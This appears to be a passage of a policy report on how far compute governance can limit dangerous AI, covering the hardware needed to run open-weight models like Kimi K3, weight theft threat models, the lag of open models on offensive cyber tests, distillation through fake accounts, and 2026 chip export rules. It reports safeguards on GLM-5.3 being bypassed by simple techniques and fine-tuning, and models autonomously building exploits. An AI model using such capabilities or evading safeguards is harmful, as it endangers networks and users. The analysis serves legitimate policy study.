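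A small helper model increased speed more than the extra chips did. It predicts the next seven tokens, and Kimi K3 checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. This raised the speed to 331 tokens a second on eight chips and 370 on 16. At 331 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take three and a half days. An agent that used 100 million tokens would need less time, because much of that total would be text it rereads, which chips can process in parallel.

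Serving many people at once is far more efficient than serving one, though each user gets slower answers. The chips can read a parameter from memory once and use it for many users' tokens. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip in its high-throughput tests, compared with 14 per chip for a single user on eight chips.

To reach that efficiency, an operator spreads the experts over many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, which creates a lot of traffic between chips. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends groups of 64 or more chips with fast links between them. With 64 chips, each holds only 14 of the 896 experts per layer, which leaves more room for users' conversations. The recommendation is for running an efficient service, but eight chips are enough to run the model.

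At 2,000 tokens a second, a GB300 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second on Kimi K3. Earlier sections assumed the same rate for an H100, but a GB300 can run about two and a half times as fast. The inference estimates in those sections are therefore somewhat optimistic, even for a well-run service.

### Older chips, heavier compression and ordinary memory

Someone who can't get eight of the newest chips can compress the model further. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, offers a "1-bit" version of Kimi K3 that takes 594 GB, or about 1.7 bits per parameter on average, and a "2-bit" version that takes 861 GB. It reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 79% for the 1-bit version and 90% for the 2-bit version, which appears to be how often the compressed model's top-ranked token matches the original's.

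A different token isn't necessarily worse, since many sentences can express the same thing. But an agent working for hours makes many thousands of choices, and a wrong command early can spoil everything after it. Moonshot trained the model to tolerate four-bit weights, whereas these versions were compressed after training, so they probably lose more performance. How much they lose on long hacking or laboratory-planning tasks is unknown.

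Compression lets a single older server run a degraded copy of a model that would otherwise need three such servers. qtum's Hugging Face page *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes two compressed versions, of about 580 and 540 GB, that ran on one server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary processor memory. The smaller version leaves out 64 of the 896 experts. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.96, compared with 1.92 for the larger version, but the difference was within the margin of error.

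Processor memory can also replace most of the graphics chips. It costs less per gigabyte, but a processor typically reads it at a few hundred gigabytes a second, far below the 8 TB a second of a modern AI chip. Unsloth says its smallest version needs at least 610 GB of memory, which a high-end workstation can provide. According to 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*, one user ran a 2-bit version with 768 GB of processor memory and two RTX 5090s. This is a single informal report, and a standard speed test crashed on the same machine.

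The table shows how these choices affect the time it takes to generate a long answer of 10,000 tokens. The figure for four B200s comes from a demonstration in Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*.

| Hardware | Version | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300s with a helper model | As released | 370 | 27 seconds |
| 8 GB300s | As released | 111 | 90 seconds |
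| 4 B200s | 1-bit | 36 | 4.6 minutes |
| 2 RTX 5090s and 768 GB of processor memory | 2-bit | 4 | 42 minutes |

The home machine is fast enough for someone with a few questions who can wait an hour for each answer, but it is far too slow for a long cyberattack. Generating 100 million tokens at four a second would take more than nine months. Even reading that many at the 50 to 70 tokens a second the user reported would take about two to three weeks.

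### Models that fit on one gaming card

Running a smaller model is cheaper. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at four bits per parameter, half the memory of an RTX 5090. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one such card, costing under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

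By December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the lag at a year or less and concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. If that held for dangerous capabilities, controlling large clusters could delay their spread to people's homes by at most a year.

More recent evidence doesn't settle whether it still holds. A May 2026 update listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January at four months, but that covers open models of any size. The best of those are now too large for gaming cards (Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB), so a short lag for open weights no longer implies a short one for home computers. AI Engineer (2026) reports a forecast by Ahmad Osman, which he called conservative, that a future model as good as GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open model, will fit on one RTX 5090 in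 about 18 months. That would still be longer than Epoch AI's estimate, and GLM-5.2 was already behind the frontier.

Small models can also do harm without catching up to large ones. Puri argues that they are a separate safety problem because they are improving quickly and rules designed for large models don't address them. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to average 35% on six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year.

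To estimate the hardware a criminal would need, Puri broke past campaigns down into the posts, images and voice recordings they involved, then measured the computing work needed to generate each with models under 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, would be enough for every campaign in the study. Ten used V100s would cost a few thousand dollars in total.

The text campaigns need very little compute by AI standards. Puri's example is the automated accounts that published about 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. If each post took 50 tokens, a 30-billion-parameter model could write 100,000 of them with 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 12 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation.

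Puri's simulation measures computing power but doesn't test whether such small models are good enough to make a campaign succeed. One experiment that Puri cites suggests they are, since a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than the human control group. But the effect of the original Brexit posts on voters is uncertain, and generating text is only part of a disinformation campaign.

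Lower compute limits would be a poor way to prevent these crimes. Puri also measured ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, recognising objects for self-driving cars and transcribing phone calls, and all of it took more compute than the criminal campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the criminals would therefore also block this legitimate work. Puri prefers capability tests, defensive AI and more resilient institutions, though none of these is easy.

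### What a thief would still need

Closed models can reach people without large clusters too, if someone steals the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how this might happen and who could do it. It sorts attackers into five groups by the resources behind an operation:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts;
3. criminal syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders;
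4. leading state-backed groups in their standard operations;
5. the most capable states in their highest-priority operations.

RAND lists 38 ways to get closer to the weights, from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of them are probably out of reach for the first three groups of attackers but feasible for states. The experts disagreed most about what states can do, but generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. At least one leading model had already leaked when RAND wrote.

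The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, because copying 1.56 TB at a gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. For companies that want protection from state-backed groups, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. A limit of one megabit per second would make the same copy take nearly five months, giving security staff much more time to notice it.

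RAND says that thieves who have the weights need only compute for inference and the model's architecture, meaning the plan of how the parameters fit together. It estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for 2024 models. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it takes up little space and many engineers know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

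A thief would also need software to run the model and people to maintain it, which can take a lot of work, as it did for Kimi K3. Moonshot shared that model's design with vLLM's developers before the release, and Nvidia and AMD contributed code. Together they had to redesign how the software reuses text it has already processed. Someone who stole a closed model would have to do this kind of work without the developer's help, unless they also stole the serving code.

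This is only a modest obstacle, though. Much of that work made Kimi K3 faster or cheaper to run, and a thief with one target can put up with a slow model. AI can also replace some of the staff. Moonshot AI says that late in Kimi K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code.

The thieves best able to steal well-protected weights are the most likely to have the hardware to run them. A state that can break into a leading AI company can almost certainly find a few servers and the engineers to operate them. An insider might have neither, but could sell or publish the weights without any AI chips.

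### From one copy to a national service

Running many agents at once takes much more hardware. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* includes a set-up that ran up to 56 agent sessions at once on 16 GB200 chips, which pair B200s with an Nvidia processor. At that rate, a thousand agents would need 18 such groups, or 288 chips. The true number may be lower, because the test didn't go above 56 sessions and the set-up might be able to handle more.

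For a national service, suppose 50 million people each use 50,000 generated tokens a day. That comes to 29 million tokens a second, which would require about 14,500 chips at 2,000 tokens a second each, and more for busy hours. The table compares these uses with the training run from the first section, counting each newer chip as two and a half H100s.

| Use | Newer chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
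| One copy of Kimi K3 | 8 | 20 |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum for a service | 64 | 160 |
| A thousand agents | 288 | 720 |
| A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 13,000 | 32,000 |
| A national service | 14,500 | 36,000 |
| A million agents | 286,000 | 715,000 |

If a government limited each owner to the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, no single owner could complete the training run in 90 days, offer the national service or operate a million agents. But a thousand agents would use only 7% of that limit. Even a limit of 500 H100s would let one owner run about 700 agents, enough to attack many networks at once.

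The 16-H100 limit on unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. The hardware needed to run a full-quality copy of Kimi K3 just exceeds it, but the setups for the 1-bit version on four B200s, equivalent to about ten H100s, and the compressed versions on eight H100s fall below it. A limit based on arithmetic speed would also do little to restrict workstations that rely on processor memory.

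A limit on a country's total number of chips works differently from a limit on each owner. It makes a nationwide service harder to provide and forces companies to choose between serving customers and training new models. But it does little to stop a government or a determined group from setting aside eight chips for one purpose. The chips also don't have to be American, because vLLM links to a version of Kimi K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips.

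A cap on chip numbers can therefore restrict frontier training, mass-market services and very large numbers of agents. To stop one person from running one compressed copy, the cap would have to cover single servers and some workstations, many of which universities and ordinary businesses already own.

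## How far the cheaper routes depend on someone else's frontier training run

Anyone who runs Kimi K3 on a single server still relies on the much larger cluster where Moonshot AI trained it. Defenders of cluster governance correctly point out that every low-compute route has this dependence, since people can only fine-tune, distil or run a model that somebody has already trained. But that doesn't settle how much control governments would gain by overseeing future runs. Someone who already has good enough weights doesn't need another run, and developers with less compute than the leaders can make a lot of progress on their own.

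The dependence appears as a delay, called the frontier lag, between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in another, such as an open-weight one. Most recent estimates put the lag for open-weight models at two to ten months. On the hardest tasks, the gap can be much larger than these estimates suggest, although in hacking, open-weight models have closed much of it within months.

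### AISI's July 2026 test of open models

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with the closed models that came before them. GLM-5.2 came out in June from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** There were 70, covering skills such as finding software flaws and cryptography. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for ten or more. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
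- **Simulated networks.** Here the model has to carry out a whole attack. The main network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI averaged ten runs per model, with up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
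| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader in hacking. In *Import AI 465*, Clark places V4-Pro's short-task results between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight months. But GLM-5.2's lag matters more than V4-Pro's because an attacker can pick the best open model.

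On the network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models sometimes look strong on tests but generalise less well.

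The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

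AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' refusals barely interfered with the testing. The results apply only to hacking. Both open models were level with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest improvements AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

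### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets toward turning each into a working attack. The highest level, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take control of the target.

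The table gives the results from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The ExploitBench scores are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives more exact figures.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
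| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The institutes turned off the American models' external safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do rather than what the public versions allow. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Using more inference could make up for one of Kimi K3's weaknesses, its low success rate on the network attack. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, a single success is weak evidence for that 10% rate, and the network is easier to attack than a real one. It has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route built in by its designers.

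The ExploitBench result is harder to overcome with repeated attempts. Kimi K3 did not reach the top level on any of the 41 tasks. A model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all of them about one time in twenty, so Kimi K3 may have had some small ability to reach that level. But it was clearly far below the American models, and if its chance on a given flaw was zero, no number of attempts would have helped.

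### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

CAISI also combines results from many hacking tests on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the leader solves an easy task 99% of the time, a model 400 points behind solves it 91% of the time, but if the leader solves a harder task half the time, the trailing model solves it only 9% of the time. An average over mostly easy tasks will therefore make the two look close. Only 8 of AISI's 70 short tasks are at expert level, so a model that failed all of them and matched the leader on everything else would score at most 11 percentage points lower.

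Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model would need a 93.1% success rate per step to complete 10% of attacks, and 98.7% to complete 65%. Kimi K3 and the American models got somewhat further than this calculation predicts, partly because real steps vary in difficulty, but it explains how two models can seem similar on short tests and very different on a complete job.

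GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, shows the same pattern. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of reasoning about software flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But when the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, it completed only three even once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed seven of 11 scenarios in a similar test. The two sets of scenarios differ in size and may differ in difficulty, but three of 13 was still Irregular's best result for an open model.

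A gap measured in months is also hard to interpret, because models can improve a little or a lot in a month. An open model that matches the best closed models of three months ago is three months behind whether the leading developers have since made a small improvement or a breakthrough.

### What the later estimates measure

Several other estimates test and define the lag differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI's estimate cover general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

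| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average over January to May on an index of many tests | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
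| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various skills | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that developers of open models tune them more heavily for the public ones. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. Another is that the leading companies don't release some of their best models, so a comparison of released models leaves them out.

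The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on how it is defined. Raschka counts from the date a closed model first reached the open model's score, while Epoch AI counts from the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the open one. Suppose the best closed model scored 100 in January and no other closed model beat it until one scored 120 in June. An open model that scores 100 in July is six months behind by Raschka's method but only one month behind by Epoch AI's.

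Raschka's figure also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag went from 64 to 93 days in a month. On the same index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323. The closed leaders took 84 days to gain those 14 points. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 and led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 31 points. That gap is more than twice what the leaders had earlier gained in a similar period, which a lag of three months doesn't show.

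It's hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months for hacking is more recent than AISI's but used different tests. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert judges more roughly that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

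### What the best closed models can do now

In December 2026, AISI reported results from a much harder network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as an enterprise network with no intentionally planted way in. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

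| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability, but rates the two newer models "Critical". A model can qualify for that rating if, without human help, it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them (OpenAI).

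The test still made things easier for the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% success on long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate test on real software and hardware.

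For open models, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, matters more than the exact success rate. Performance on Zero Energy went from complete failure to complete success in one generation, so an open model one generation behind might not manage the attack at all. General scores would be little guide to this. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index and GPT-6 Astra 53, but a similar score doesn't mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into Zero Energy.

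### Whether a student can pass its teacher

If followers could only imitate the leaders' models, their own models could never be more capable. Distillation in its original form does aim at imitation, and a student model that matched all of the teacher's probabilities would be a copy of it.

A developer who can check the teacher's answers may be able to train a student that is more reliable than the teacher is in a single attempt. Suppose the teacher has a 40% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind on any one attempt. With ten attempts at each, it will solve about 99% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.6^10). The developer can discard the wrong answers and train the student on the rest, which will include correct solutions to nearly every problem. The student gains nothing from problems the teacher never solves, so for those it needs another teacher, new data or reinforcement learning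 on its own attempts.

Moonshot AI's Kimi may be an example of a distilled model overtaking the model it learned from. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Willison cites. The accusation is unproven, and two points on a general index is a narrow lead.

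Even if the accusation is right, Moonshot needed a lot of compute of its own. If it pretrained Kimi K3 on as much text as Kimi K2 (15.5 trillion tokens), pretraining alone took about 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 3,100 H100s running for 90 days. A small group without such a base model could still train a model that surpasses its teacher at a narrow skill, but probably not in general capability.

The Decoder suggests that distillation also explains why Kimi K3 was so weak on ExploitBench. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a student trained on Claude's public answers would learn general programming but see few examples of serious attacks. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have done less work on hacking. The American models made their own big jump only in April.

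The weakness didn't last long in open models, whatever its cause. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, more than double GLM-5.2's score. A developer can train this skill without attack examples from a teacher model, because software can check whether an attack worked and reinforcement learning can use the result as a reward. Answers in biology are harder to check, so a student model there would have more trouble going beyond the answers its teacher would give.

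In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead through reinforcement learning based directly on feedback from their users. Outsiders can't easily copy this because they would need many users of their own.

### If large training runs stopped everywhere

If every government banned new training runs above 10^25 FLOP and the ban held, people could still fine-tune existing open models. Even a project the size of Cursor's, at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be legal if the ban counted only new compute. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling access to their current models, other developers could distil them and would probably match much of what they can do. Longer inference would improve performance further, until each model reached its plateau.

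Developers could also keep training new models below the limit, and several good ones already fit under it. According to Epoch AI's data, training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

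This comparison gives a rough upper limit on how much Moonshot depended on other companies' models. At the sixfold yearly rate used earlier, better software would explain a factor of about 2.3 over those five and a half months, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. If distilling those models accounted for all of the remainder, losing access to them would have set Moonshot back by about 11 months. The true figure could be much lower, because efficient engineering may also have contributed and Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

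A worldwide ban would therefore slow the cheaper routes considerably without stopping them.

### If only some countries restricted them

The best open weights now come from China, so an American ban would not cover them. Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil, which might slow them down. But anyone who fine-tunes or runs Chinese models would keep getting better ones.

If China restricted its developers and the United States did not, the best open model on Raschka's index would be Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. For people who rely on open weights, restrictions in one country delay progress only by the gap between that country's best open model and the best one published elsewhere, currently a few months at most. Joint restrictions would cause a much longer delay, because the leading open and closed models all come from these two countries.

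### If training continued but weights and outputs stayed closed

Leading companies could also keep training new models but use them only internally. Unless someone stole those models, outsiders could not fine-tune them, run them or distil their answers. The cheaper routes would then depend on older models and on whatever smaller developers could train themselves.

Anthropic tried a partial version of this when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's American counterpart also rated GLM-5.3 the best open model at hacking. Limiting access to one model evidently delayed others by only about four or five months.

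That case is only a partial test of what happens when every leading developer withholds both weights and answers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 or other models. If every leading developer had withheld both, the delay might have been closer to the 15 months calculated earlier for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Chinese companies would also have to take part, since they would otherwise publish their own weights.

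### If the weights are already public

Once a sufficiently capable model is public, an attacker no longer depends on any future training run. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and fine-tuning can remove refusals altogether. Developers can also use an open model as a teacher for smaller ones that need less hardware, and no company can revoke their access to it.

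*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would give attackers less time to do this.

An attacker who wants the abilities GPT-6.2 Astra showed on Zero Energy, without OpenAI's safeguards, probably still has to wait for a better open-weight model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if open models lag by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes that somebody trains such a model and publishes its weights.

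## What happened when access to models and overseas chips was restricted in 2026

In 2026, American companies and officials tried to slow the Chinese developers that publish the best open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, and the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to American chips in other countries. By late November, people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot AI had told Reuters about delays. The restrictions probably caused some of the delays, but the chip rule was only a week old, and much of the evidence is about what insiders expected to happen.

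### The measures, from April to November

The White House responded on April 23, two months after Anthropic's February accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out what the government promised to do:

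- tell American AI companies who was trying to distil their models, and how;
- help the companies coordinate their defences;
- develop best practices with them;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* describes the memorandum as a policy statement that announced no sanctions. Defense One (2026) notes that it names no company. Asia Times reports that the memorandum also acknowledges that models distilled this way don't match the full performance of the originals. A day later, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about the three Chinese companies.

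The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on April 22, would go further. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of offenders and update its assessment every year for three years. Officials would decide whether to add the offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and the president could freeze their assets.

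The president wouldn't have to use that power. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the president offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops. After the committee vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president. The assessment it requires might be as useful as its sanctions, since it would cover how much each Chinese company depends on distillation, which is still disputed.

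In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September, Anthropic described five distillation campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

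February's total was 16 million. The two totals may cover periods of different lengths, and Anthropic may have got better at finding such campaigns, so distillation didn't necessarily grow twelvefold. But nothing in these figures suggests that the April memorandum deterred anyone.

China's commerce ministry replies that distillation is standard practice and that American companies do it too. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. The reply is partly right, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Anthropic's complaint is that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service. That answers the charge of hypocrisy reasonably well, but it also shows why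 enforcement is difficult, since a permitted customer and a banned one can send the same request.

Meanwhile, developers had been strengthening their own safeguards. CNAS describes identity checks on new customers, monitoring for unusual traffic, automatic screening of prompts, and searches of past activity. Many American developers also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, because such reasoning is especially useful for training a student model.

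The Commerce Department's rule took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions (BIS, 2026).

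"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several other features:

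- The threshold applies to linked data centres together if they share work and data as a single system.
- The rule also covers chips that someone delivered for another purpose and later transfers to this use.
- Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers.

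The rule also formally removed an export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in a January 2025 rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that earlier rule. The US government therefore tightened its controls on chips while dropping a category it could have used to control weights.

### What insiders told Reuters

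Reuters reported on November 26 that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Two people said the model was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

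Moonshot AI rents computing power abroad to train its models, so it depends more on foreign data centres. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more, which would put the release of Kimi K4 at around the middle of 2027. KIberblick also reports, citing the news site The Information, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

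Moonshot and Z.ai were already adapting. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot was also trying to rent more chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai had partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

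Z.ai also kept releasing models. On November 23 it published GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai partly made up for the missing GLM-5.5 with better engineering.

That claim comes from the developer, and parameter counts alone don't show how much compute Z.ai saved. A model can use more computation per token without having more parameters, for example by running the same layers several times. If training compute rose in proportion to parameters, matching a model three to four times larger would equal about seven to nine months of ordinary software progress at the sixfold yearly rate used earlier. That is longer than the delay to GLM-5.5 that Reuters' sources described, but the gain would not necessarily make the larger model unnecessary, because Z.ai could use the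 same design there too.

### Why developers can't easily close access

A developer that wants to keep Chinese competitors away from its model has to know who is using it, but often doesn't, because a request can pass through several businesses before reaching the model. The table summarises who can see what, based mainly on CNAS's account.

| Who handles the request | What they can see | What limits their response |
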